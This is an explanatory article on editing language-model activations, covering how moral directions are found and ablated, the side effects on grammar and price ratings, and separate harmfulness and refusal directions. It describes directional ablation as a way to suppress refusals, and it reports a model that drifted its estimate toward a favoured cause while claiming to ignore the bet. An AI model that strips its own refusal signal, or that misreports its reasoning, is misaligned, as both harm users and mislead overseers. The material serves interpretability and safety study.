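# Side Effects of Removing Moral and Valence Directions on Harm Recognition and Refusal in Language Models

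## Directions in a language model and how they are removed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in these activations that are associated with attributes of a text, such as its sentiment or truth, and can change the model's behavior by strengthening or removing those patterns. One such edit suppresses the pattern that separates descriptions of good deeds from descriptions of bad ones. This can correct a bias, but it may also weaken safety, because the same pattern may help the model detect and refuse harmful requests.

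The bias shows up in sentences such as "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult." On a scale from −10 to 10, human raters gave this sentence an average of 8.22 for grammaticality, while Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, gave it −3.77. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that editing the moral pattern brought the model's grammar ratings closer to the human ones. A developer who wants a fair grammar checker would want this edit, but whether it is safe in a model that also has to refuse dangerous requests depends on what it does to the activations. More than one operation is called removal.

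### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's existing vector.

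*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass results to one another by writing to the stream and reading from it, and the stream itself does no processing. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

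Each layer's update is added to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer writes its negative. Moral information from an early layer can therefore still be present many layers later, when the model is computing a grammar score to which that information is irrelevant. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate, such as the 412th, to represent morality. Researchers instead look for a direction, which is a unit vector that mixes many coordinates and along which activations vary with the attribute.

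The classic illustration, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, comes from word vectors. Subtract the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" and the result is close to "king" minus "queen". The same offset marks gender in both pairs, whatever else the words mean. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to abstract concepts inside language models. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, write an activation h as

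h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Here b is an offset that is the same for every input, each v is a unit direction nearly perpendicular to the others, and each α is the amount of that concept in the text. One measures α by taking the dot product of the activation with v, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Strictly, one should subtract b from the activation first, but many papers skip that step, which will matter below.

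How literally to take the formula is open to dispute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations they treat as the same. Editing a model requires only a modest version. Moving activations along v has to change the target behaviour and leave other behaviour more or less unchanged, and the second condition is harder to meet.

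### Finding a direction by subtracting means

The usual way to find a direction is the difference of means. Cho and colleagues took 48 sentences describing good actions, such as smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and 48 describing bad ones, such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. They ran each sentence through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token, averaged each set separately at each layer, and subtracted:

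d = mean(good) − mean(bad), v = d / |d|

Dividing the difference d by its length |d| gives a unit vector. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with the good sentences averaging (2, 3) and the bad ones (−1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the moral direction is v = (0.6, 0.8).

The subtraction works because whatever the two sets share cancels out. Both are in English and in the first person, so neither property contributes to d. But any other average difference between the sets remains. Karlekar and colleagues looked for a direction for grammatical number, singular against plural, using examples in which 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. On new sentences with the same pairing, the difference-of-means direction identified number correctly 93% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% when the pairing was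 removed and to 6% when it was reversed. A detector of relative clauses that carried no information about number would score about 95%, 50% and 5%, so the "number" direction was in effect a relative-clause direction. The result was the same in all three models they tried. The moral sets may have a similar problem, since rescues and mass-casualty attacks differ in more than their morality.

A faulty direction can still change a model's behaviour. In one of the three models, GPT-2, an edit along the same direction still made the opposite verb form more likely on the sentences where the direction's accuracy was 6%. Conversely, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) caution in *Representation Engineering* that a direction good enough for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it. A direction should therefore pass separate tests of measurement and intervention.

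A clean separation between two sets of texts also doesn't prove much. Residual streams have thousands of dimensions and the sets are small, so some direction will separate almost any two sets. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained a linear classifier on 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions and got perfect accuracy on those prompts even after randomly shuffling the labels. On held-out prompts, classifiers trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, which is chance, while those trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100% across eight models. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, had warned that a randomly chosen set of images will also produce a vector, and they retrained each vector, typically 500 times, to see whether its effects were stable.

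Where the activations are read also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the edit fixed and varied only the texts and token positions that supplied the activations. The edit's success changed substantially as a result, across three models and four families of tasks. The strongest signals came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. This suggests that a direction taken from sentences about wrongdoing may differ from one taken just before an answer, even when both have the same label.

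### Adding, removing and reversing

Suppose the sentence about the abandoned children has the activation h = (−1, −3). Its moral score is h·v = (−1)(0.6) + (−3)(0.8) = −3, well on the bad side. Subtracting the moral component, −3v = (−1.8, −2.4), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which represents everything else about the sentence, including its grammar.

Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

h + a·v

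With a = 2, the activation becomes (−1, −3) + (1.2, 1.6) = (0.2, −1.4), and the moral score rises from −3 to −1. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) presents this as the standard form of steering. It adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the text, so the moral score of an already good sentence rises too.

Projecting out, also known as directional ablation, subtracts exactly the component that the activation has along v:

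h − (h·v)v

For the example, this gives (−1, −3) + 3(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The score is now zero, and the part of the vector perpendicular to the direction is unchanged. Here the size of the correction depends on the text, since it is proportional to how far the text's score is from zero.

Double ablation subtracts the same component twice:

h − 2(h·v)v

The result is (−1, −3) + 6(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8), with a score of +3. This is also the unedited activation of a second sentence, which is about a good deed and differs from the first only in its moral score.

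| Edit | Bad deed | Score | Good deed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −3) | −3 | (2.6, 1.8) | +3 |
| Steering, a = 2 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | (3.8, 3.4) | +5 |
| Projecting out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Double ablation | (2.6, 1.8) | +3 | (−1, −3) | −3 |

Projecting out makes the two sentences identical. Double ablation makes them trade places.

Subtracting an activation's component along v twice reflects the activation, as in a mirror. The mirror is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to v, which contains all activations with a moral score of zero. The first subtraction moves the activation onto this surface, and the second moves it an equal distance out the other side. This is called a Householder reflection, and *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) took it as a starting point for a method of editing activations because it preserves a vector's length.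 In the example, the length is about 3.16 before and after the reflection, whereas projecting out the component shrinks it to 1. Reflecting again restores the original activation.

Double ablation therefore erases nothing, and a classifier at the edited layer could read the moral content as well as before if its labels were swapped. But the edit changes the signal that later layers receive. Projecting out leaves a layer that relies on this axis with no signal, while double ablation gives it a reversed one, with abandonment in place of rescue and vice versa. If a model's refusals depend on the axis, the two edits could cause quite different failures, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

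Cho and colleagues tried single ablation, but it did not reliably shift moral ratings in their validation tests, so they used double ablation for the remaining experiments. They are not certain why single ablation worked less well. Their improved grammar ratings therefore come from a model with its moral signal reversed, and whether removing the signal would bring the same benefit remains an open question. The label alone does not show which edit a study made. Frank, for example, writes the projection with an adjustable strength α, as h − α(h·v)v, which multiplies the component by 1 − α. At α = 0.5 half of the component remains, at 1 none does, and at 3 it is reversed and twice as large.

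The mirror passes through the origin, but the offset b may put the neutral point between good and bad somewhere else. Subtracting one mean from another cancels b, so the direction v alone does not determine where neutral is. Suppose good sentences average +7 along v, bad ones +1, and neutral ones +4. Projecting out v sends them all to 0, which is further toward the bad end than the bad sentences were. Double ablation sends them to −7, −1 and −4, which reverses their order but puts none of them where the good sentences were. The exchange in the table requires the origin to lie midway between good and bad. Karlekar and colleagues avoid the problem with a formula that measures the component from b and moves it to a chosen value, whereas the ablation formula in *Value Entanglement* measures it from zero.

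Removing v also changes the readings for other concepts, unless their directions are exactly perpendicular to v. If a second unit direction u has u·v = 0.5, projecting out v changes the reading along u by half the moral score, which here raises it by 1.5. Double ablation raises it by 3. Kim and colleagues found that, in image models, related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have directions far from perpendicular. Harm and immorality are also related concepts, so their directions may not be perpendicular either.

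### Edits at run time and edits to the weights

Software can apply all three formulas while the model runs. It intercepts the residual stream at a chosen layer, changes it, and lets the computation continue. The weights, which are the numbers set during training, do not change, and the edit ends when someone switches it off. Cho and colleagues applied their edits this way, at every token position but at only one layer at a time.

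An editor can also build a projection into the weights. The matrices that write to the residual stream are linear, so removing the component along v from a matrix's output at run time gives the same result as permanently removing it from the matrix. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) both describe this equivalence. It holds when the run-time edit covers every contribution to the stream. An edit at a single layer is weaker because later layers can write along v again.

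Reflections are harder to repeat across layers than projections. Projecting out a direction twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the edit can be repeated at every layer. But a second reflection undoes the first, so a double ablation with the same v at two successive layers would restore the old content along v and reverse only what the layer in between had added.

Weight edits can be limited to parts of a model. *SWEET* (2026) removes a direction from the output of only selected neurons and attention heads, to make a model's reasoning depend less on irrelevant features of a problem. *Steer2Edit* (2026) likewise turns steering vectors into changes to individual components. Zou and colleagues instead trained small add-on matrices to produce the desired activations. Merging these matrices into the model avoids any extra computation when it runs.

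The practical difference for safety is that a developer can limit a run-time edit to particular tasks, while a weight edit affects every request, including ones the developer did not anticipate. For example, if a developer turns on a run-time edit only for grammar ratings, the original model still handles a request for help with a crime.

In 2017 Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers and used them to measure, for example, how much the label "zebra" depends on stripes. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the name "representation engineering" for methods of reading and controlling such directions in language models, including adding them and projecting them out. The 2024 refusal work then used directional ablation to suppress a model's refusals by removing the direction behind them. *Value Entanglement* cites that work for its own ablations. Apart from the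 factor of two, it improved a grammar rating by applying the same operation to a different direction.

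## How moral content distorts judgments of grammar and price

Testing whether moral content affects grammar ratings requires sentences in which morality and grammar vary independently. Cho and colleagues created 68 such sentences by writing each of 17 actions four times, with zero, one, two to three, and four or more grammatical errors. Seven of the actions are good, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, seven are bad, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication, and three are neutral, such as taking the elevator instead of the stairs. In the version with the most errors, the kidney donation reads "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes."

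A second set of 68 sentences varies price in the same way, pairing each of the 17 actions with four versions of an irrelevant object. The kidney donor notices a $25 Casio watch on the nurse's wrist in one sentence and a $39,500 Patek Philippe in another. The narrator who abandons the children does so next to one of four motorcycles.

For grammar, the standard of comparison is human ratings. One group of native English speakers rated the sentences for morality and a different group rated them for grammaticality, with 41 raters per sentence. The average ratings had a correlation of r = .05, which means that people's judgments of morality and grammaticality had almost no linear relation. For price, the standard is the logarithm of the object's retail price.

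"I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" is grammatical, but it counts as having one error because the original was in the past tense. Raters gave it 8.56. The kidney sentence was changed to the present tense in the same way but got only 0.83. Such oddities seem to average out over the whole set, since the human correlation is so close to zero.

### Which models show the bias

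Each model rated the sentences on the same scale from −10 to 10, in random batches of ten. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings correlated with its moral ratings at r = .46 (.48 in a later table of the paper). For price the correlation was .73, so the model tended to rate an object as more valuable if someone nearby was doing a good deed.

Qwen2.5 7B can roughly estimate what things cost. When Cho and colleagues showed it the objects alone, its price ratings correlated with retail price at r = .78. When the objects appeared in the moral sentences, the correlation dropped to .30 or less. In those sentences, the moral level of the deed clearly affected the price ratings, while the effect of the object's price tier just missed statistical significance (p = .06).

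Grammar and price do not distort the model's moral judgments in the same way. Its moral ratings correlated with human moral ratings at .97 and hardly at all with grammar (.06) or price (.00). The model still rates a kidney donation as a good deed when it is described in broken English, but it does not rate a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children as well formed. Cho and colleagues are not certain why, but they suggest that training may emphasise moral evaluation more than the other kinds.

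Among more than 30 models, moral content significantly affected grammar ratings in 11 and price ratings in 19. The older GPT-3.5, which is not included in these counts, showed both effects. The table gives a selection. An ideal grammar rater would score about .05 in the first column, as the human raters did, and an ideal price rater would score 0 in the third.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with real price |
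|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .45 | .72 | .73 | .30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .37 | .84 | .57 | .56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .41 | .80 | .89 | .03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .81 | .89 | .15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | .08 | .95 | .04 | .87 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .09 | .96 | .46 | .61 |
| GPT-5.4 | .07 | .96 | .03 | .95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .98 | .00 | .94 |

All 11 models in the grammar group have open weights. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the effect for price but not grammar, and the larger models in the same families showed it for neither. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen2.5 72B has both biases and OpenAI's much smaller open model, GPT-OSS 20B, has neither.

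Closed models might still have the problem internally and correct it before answering. Outsiders cannot read their activations, so Cho and colleagues tested embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. In OpenAI's embedding model, a sentence's position along the grammar direction correlated with human moral ratings at .68 and with human grammar ratings at only .14. This is weak evidence about GPT-5.4, because an embedding model is a separate product from a chat model, and a "grammar" direction that correlates so weakly with grammar ratings may be a bad measure.

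*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that moral content can distort large models' judgments. It asked frontier models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side was the good one. In one run, where the good cause needed a figure below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 first arrived at 54 million, then lowered its estimate to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

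The effect in the giraffe task is related to value entanglement but distinct from it. In the giraffe task, the moral content is in the consequences of the answer, whereas in the grammar task it is in the text the model judges. Betley and colleagues did not edit any activations, so it is unknown whether a moral direction contributes to the giraffe estimates.

### The overlap inside the models

The ratings alone don't show where the mixing happens. Cho and colleagues therefore built a grammar direction and a price direction by subtracting means, as they had for the moral direction, and measured each test sentence's position along all three.

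At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammar directions correlated at .75. The asymmetry in the ratings appeared here too. Moral content strongly affected a sentence's position along the grammar direction, even more than grammatical errors did, but the errors had no significant effect on its position along the moral direction.

The price results are more puzzling because they don't fit well with a simple account in which the moral and price directions lie close together and one affects the other. In early layers, positions along the two directions had a moderate positive correlation, as the ratings would suggest. In the middle layers the correlation turned sharply negative, reaching −.80 at layer 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, and Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar reversals. A good deed therefore pushed the sentence toward the cheap end of the price direction in those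 layers, although the model went on to rate the object as more valuable. The middle layers are also where the edit improved price ratings.

Cho and colleagues also looked for the overlap in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Base models are poor at giving ratings on a scale, so this test used only positions along the directions. In all three base models, moral positions correlated significantly with both grammar and price positions. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the base model and the assistant were statistically indistinguishable.

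In Mistral Small 24B, by contrast, the base and assistant correlations differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers tested. A difference above 1 means that one correlation is positive and the other negative, so further training reversed the relation at those layers. Text prediction alone does seem to produce some overlap, perhaps because English uses "good" for deeds, sentences and objects, but nobody has shown that base models make the biased judgments.

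### What reversing the moral direction did

The double ablation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B brought the model's grammar ratings closer to human ones. It also raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from about .20 to .55 at the best layer. Results in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B were consistent with these findings.

The paper gives the starting figure of .20 when describing the intervention, but elsewhere it gives .30 for the unedited model, and an earlier version gave .24. The intervention tests repeatedly drew random subsamples of 34 ratings, which may explain part of the difference. Measured from .30, the improvement is .25 rather than .35. The .55 is also the best result from 28 layers, chosen using the same sentences it was measured on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences. It is still well below the .78 that the unedited model achieved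 with the objects alone.

The model's moral judgment got worse. In the middle layers, the correlation between its moral ratings and human ones fell from .92 to .68, which means their shared variance fell from 85% to 46%. Losing this much agreement with people about right and wrong changes the model substantially for many purposes, even if its grammar has improved.

A correlation of .68 after reversing the moral direction is still surprisingly high. If that direction were the model's only representation of right and wrong, the correlation should have become negative, with abandonment rated above rescue. Later layers receive only the edited activations, so much of the moral content they use must lie along other directions. This could be reassuring or alarming for refusal, depending on which part of the moral content refusal uses.

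The surviving content also suggests why single ablation might fail where double ablation works. Suppose a bad deed lowers a grammar rating by 4 points, 2 through the moral direction and 2 through other directions. Single ablation removes the moral component, which leaves a penalty of 2. Double ablation reverses that component, adding 2 points and cancelling the remaining penalty. On this account, double ablation offsets the remaining bias with an opposite one rather than removing it. Cho and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the correction depends on the two effects being about the same size, which may not hold for other tasks or kinds of text.

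Cho and colleagues checked that the edit had not simply disrupted the model by asking it to rate the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather conditions. These ratings did not get worse. The researchers counted a change in grammar or price ratings as significant only if the ratings differed from the unedited model's and the change differed from the change in the animal ratings. They also reversed the grammar direction, which made grammar ratings worse, as expected, and the price direction, which left price ratings unchanged, probably because they were so poor to begin with.

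These controls show that the edit left some unrelated judgments intact. They don't include the same edit along a random direction, which would show how much any disturbance of that size changes grammar and price ratings. More importantly for safety, the model only gave ratings on a scale and was never asked to help with something harmful, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about refusal or about whether the edited model still recognises a dangerous request.

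The description of the result has become more cautious. A 2025 workshop version by Cho and colleagues covered only grammar, and its abstract said that ablation "repaired" the conflation. The current version says that ratings improved, but that suppressing morality is "not an ideal solution to entanglement" because it may harm alignment in many other ways.

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in quite different situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cho and colleagues suspect that this happens because the training alters or flips a value axis shared by many kinds of good. Double ablation flips such an axis on purpose, so if they are right, an edit that helps a grammar checker has something in common with a known way of making models misbehave. This is still only a suspicion, which they plan to study.

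### Is it really interference?

Cho and colleagues describe the bias as interference: moral information disturbs a judgment it is irrelevant to. The intervention supports this, since changing the moral component changed the ratings. But a correlation between moral and grammar ratings could have other causes, and the current version of the paper tests several of them.

The simplest possible explanation is that the models misinterpret the question. "Value" is ambiguous, and a model asked to rate it might rate the whole scene. Adding a definition to the prompt helped more with price, where the effect remained significant in only 5 of 19 models, than with grammar, where it remained in 6 of 11. However, the definition of economic value did more than clarify the term, because it also instructed the models to leave out moral and emotional connotations. The effect on grammar persisted in Qwen2.5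 7B, whose moral–grammar correlation went from .48 to .51 with a definition.

Giving the models a few rated examples often made the distortion worse. In Qwen2.5 7B, the grammar correlation rose to .72. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before each rating eliminated the significant grammar correlation in all 11 models and the price correlation in 15 of 19. However, the price correlation remained high in Qwen2.5 7B, at .68, and rose from .56 to .69 in Gemma 2 27B.

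For most of the affected models, changing the prompt removes the bias without editing the moral direction. This weakens the practical case for the edit and suggests that "interference" describes the models' quick answers better than what they are able to work out. Reasoning does not always remove the bias, however. In the giraffe estimates, the model drifted toward the good cause while it was reasoning.

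Bad grammar might also obscure what happened in a sentence, so that a garbled good deed no longer reads as good. To test this, Cho and colleagues had the affected models repair each corrupted sentence, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the repairs with the originals. In every model, the repairs kept the people and actions at least 91% of the time. Repairs of heavily corrupted sentences often added details, such as "last night", but they were about equally faithful for good, neutral and bad deeds, and damage that is equal across moral levels can't produce a correlation with morality.

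Rarity is a better candidate, but it doesn't explain the bias, at least in Qwen2.5 7B. A model might give low scores to any improbable text, which would include ungrammatical sentences and perhaps descriptions of atrocities. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a model, correlated strongly with grammar ratings (−.59) but not significantly with moral ratings (−.15). After statistical adjustment for perplexity, the moral–grammar correlation was .49, no lower than before. In sentences chosen to have similar perplexity at every level of grammatical error, it was .40.

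A price direction that separates a Fabergé egg from a plastic one might partly track how often famous brands appear in text. Cho and colleagues therefore rebuilt the direction from generic descriptions, replacing "a Banksy painting" with "a famous painting", for example. The overlap with the moral direction remained in all three models and was larger on average.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is valence, or how pleasant a sentence is, because good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of morality and valence in the original sentences correlated at 1.00 after rounding, so those sentences can't be used to separate the two. Cho and colleagues therefore wrote new sets of sentences with no moral content, in which someone sinks into a hot bath, for example, or finds a dead rat behind a cupboard.

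Valence had little effect on grammar ratings. Its correlation with them averaged .18, compared with .37 for morality, and was significant only in Gemma 3 4B. But valence affected the price ratings of 8 of the 19 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B its correlation with price ratings was .85, higher than the .73 for morality. The headline result on price therefore comes from a model in which a pleasant scene with no moral content raises the price rating of a watch.

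A further test varied both morality and valence. In one sentence, a market trader has a miserable morning but returns the extra money when an old man overpays. In its counterpart, the trader has a wonderful morning and keeps the money. This design reduced the correlation between morality and valence to .57 in the grammar set and .67 in the price set. After adjustment for valence, moral ratings in Qwen2.5 7B still correlated with grammar ratings at .30 and with price ratings at .46. Cho and colleagues conclude that the bias reflects moral value specifically.

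That conclusion is reasonable for grammar but seems too strong for price, because the two results for Qwen2.5 7B together suggest that morality and pleasantness can each shift the price ratings. Each set contains 17 scenarios in four versions, so tests that treat the 68 sentences as independent will overstate how certain the correlations are. The controls also apply only to the ratings, not to the sentences that defined the moral direction. Those sentences differ enormously in pleasantness as well as morality, so reversing the direction may well have reversed valence too.

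### Subtracting a different bias

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is a useful comparison because researchers counted both the errors an edit fixed and the correct answers it made wrong. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied seven ways an irrelevant cue can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. For example, a user might say "I think the answer is C", or the prompt might contain a fake earlier reply in which the model chose C.

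They added the cue to questions that a model answered correctly without it. The cue changed the model's answer on some questions but not on others, and the difference of means between these two cases gave a direction for each bias. They then steered the model away from the bias along this direction at every layer, at the token just before the answer. For each model, they chose the strength that fixed the most errors while keeping at least 90% of the correct answers that the cue had not changed.

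| Model | Errors fixed | Correct answers kept | Answers fixed (rough count) | Answers spoiled (rough count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 740 | 620 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 1,120 | 280 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 760 | 260 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 740 | 540 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 440 | 240 |

The last two columns are the percentages multiplied by the number of questions of each kind. They are approximate because the percentages are averages over datasets of different sizes, but they show that an edit with good percentages can achieve very little overall. Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly despite the cues about three times as often as it followed them, so losing 5% of its correct answers nearly cancelled the gain from fixing 20% of its errors.

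The models had all answered the questions without any cue correctly before the edit, so the edit could only lower accuracy on them. The edited models got between 94% and 98% of these questions right, compared with 99% when the edit used a random direction of the same strength. A developer who left the edit on all the time would get fewer correct answers overall if misleading cues were rare enough.

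The random direction also fixed fewer than 5% of the errors that the cues had caused, so the gains came from the particular direction and not from disturbing the model in general. The moral experiment lacks this comparison with a random direction.

The two biases seem to have different origins. The cues almost never biased the answers of four of the five base models, so Gupta and colleagues concluded that later training largely shapes susceptibility to them. Moral and grammatical value, by contrast, already overlap in base models. Step-by-step reasoning complicates both edits. In a small pilot by Gupta and colleagues, the bias direction was much weaker and largely different when the model reasoned before answering.

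They also tested whether the direction for one bias could correct another. In Llama 3.1 8B, at a higher strength than in the table, a bias's own direction fixed 29.2% of errors, directions from other biases fixed 21.9% on average, and a random direction fixed 0.8%. Directions for other biases had this effect even though the directions in that model had little geometric overlap on average. The spillover was helpful here because all the affected behaviours were faults. But a developer can't assume that a moral edit will leave refusal unchanged just because the moral and refusal directions have little overlap.

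## Moral value, valence, harm and refusal told apart

The moral direction may reflect how pleasant or dangerous an act is as well as how right it is, and whether editing the direction weakens refusal depends on how much of each it reflects. These properties are easy to confuse because they usually vary together. For example, poisoning a rival is wrong, unpleasant and dangerous, and a model should refuse to help with it.

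### Four notions and five cases

Moral value is how right or wrong an act is, so it requires someone who acts. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is, whether or not anyone did wrong. Safety researchers usually call a request harmful if fulfilling it could cause harm. Harm recognition is the model's judgment, stated in words or present only in its activations, that a request or act could cause harm. Refusal is the behaviour of declining to do what the user asked.

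| Text | Moral value | Valence | Harm if the model helps | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My father died of cancer last week." | Neutral | Very unpleasant | None | Answer |
| A cheerful request for help defrauding pensioners | Wrong | Pleasant in tone | Serious | Refuse |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Neutral | Neutral, with an alarming word | None | Answer |
| "I broke my promise to my sister." | Wrong | Mildly unpleasant | None | Answer |
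| "What did I eat for breakfast today?" | Neutral | Neutral | None | Decline, for lack of information |

A model that inferred harm from valence would refuse the bereaved user and help with the fraud. One that reacted to individual words would falsely refuse the Python question, which only asks how to stop a program. A model that equated harm with wrongdoing would refuse the fraud, but it would also refuse to advise someone on apologising to a sister.

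The breakfast question shows that a model can have good reason to decline even when no harm is expected. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by computing a separate refusal direction for each set of prompts that a model should decline.

Some real cases don't fit the table neatly. For example, a user who confides suicidal thoughts has done nothing wrong and may not have asked for anything dangerous, but the risk of harm is real, and models sometimes refuse to engage. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines whether these refusals involve the same signal as refusals of ordinary harmful requests. It measures where each disclosure falls along a generic refusal direction in six open-weight models and how well that position predicts a refusal.

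A direction can be named after one of these notions but measure another. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a "refusal" direction in the usual way, as the difference between the mean activations on 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones. This direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones by construction, but it separates refused prompts from answered ones only because the model usually refuses the harmful ones. Telling harm from refusal requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

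### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such exceptions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark where the model's turn begins. Zhao and colleagues suspected that refusals form at these template tokens, so they recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, the model has processed the entire request.

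They sorted undisguised requests into four groups according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless requests served as two reference clusters. For the other two groups, accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests, they measured which reference cluster the activations were closer to.

At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. If a model wrongly refused the Python question, for example, one would expect its activation to lie among harmless requests at the end of the user's text and among refused requests a few tokens later.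 Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless requests both grouped by harmfulness in every model they tested.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another reading of the result at the end of the prompt. The activations there might still encode harmfulness, and the model might refuse a harmless request because by that point it has misjudged the request as harmful. Clustering can't distinguish this from activations that encode refusal instead of harmfulness, so the argument needs an intervention.

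Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Yet adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request made the model refuse it. Because the effect was the same, this test on ordinary requests does not show what each direction does.

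### The reply-inversion test

The reply-inversion test avoids this problem by setting up a case where recognising harm and sounding like a refusal require opposite words.

1. The researchers take an instruction, such as making a cake, and restate it as something the user wants to do.
2. They append a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
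3. They record the answer without any edit.
4. They steer the activations along one of the two directions and ask again.

A model that recognises harm now has to answer with an agreeable word, while "No" is typical of refusals. The table shows the typical answers, using examples from Zhao and colleagues' slides.

| Request | No edit | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
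| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. The answer moved away from "No", so the direction can't merely be pushing the model toward refusal words. Adding the refusal direction left the answer about the cake unchanged. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model's judgment of harm had not changed either.

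The cake example is weak evidence for that interpretation. "No" is the correct answer, but the refusal direction also promotes words like "No", so the model would probably have given the same answer even if its judgment had changed. The bomb example is more informative. If the refusal direction had represented "this is harmful", adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". Instead the model answered "No", as if the request were safe, which is hard to explain unless the direction acts mainly on the choice of words.

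A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary raised a different objection, about what counts as refusal. The "refusal rate" was the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry" in the experiment with ordinary requests, but the share of replies that said "No" in the inversion test. The reader argued that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produced "No", then it had failed to cause a refusal, which might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The reader accepted that the test still showed a difference between the two directions.

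Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the rate in the inversion test was the rate of "No" answers, and explained that the prompt had forced the model to choose between "No" and "Certainly". They described "refusal direction" as a functional name. They said the direction makes the model produce words that mean refusal in context, which may be shallower than a decision not to answer. The reader then asked what would happen without the forced choice. Zhao and colleagues expected mixed results. The model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes reply with something like "No".

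That reply suggests that the refusal direction controls wording, and it leaves open whether models separately represent declining to help. For a moral edit, the harmfulness direction is therefore more important to protect than the refusal direction, since it appears to encode the judgment that a refusal should be based on.

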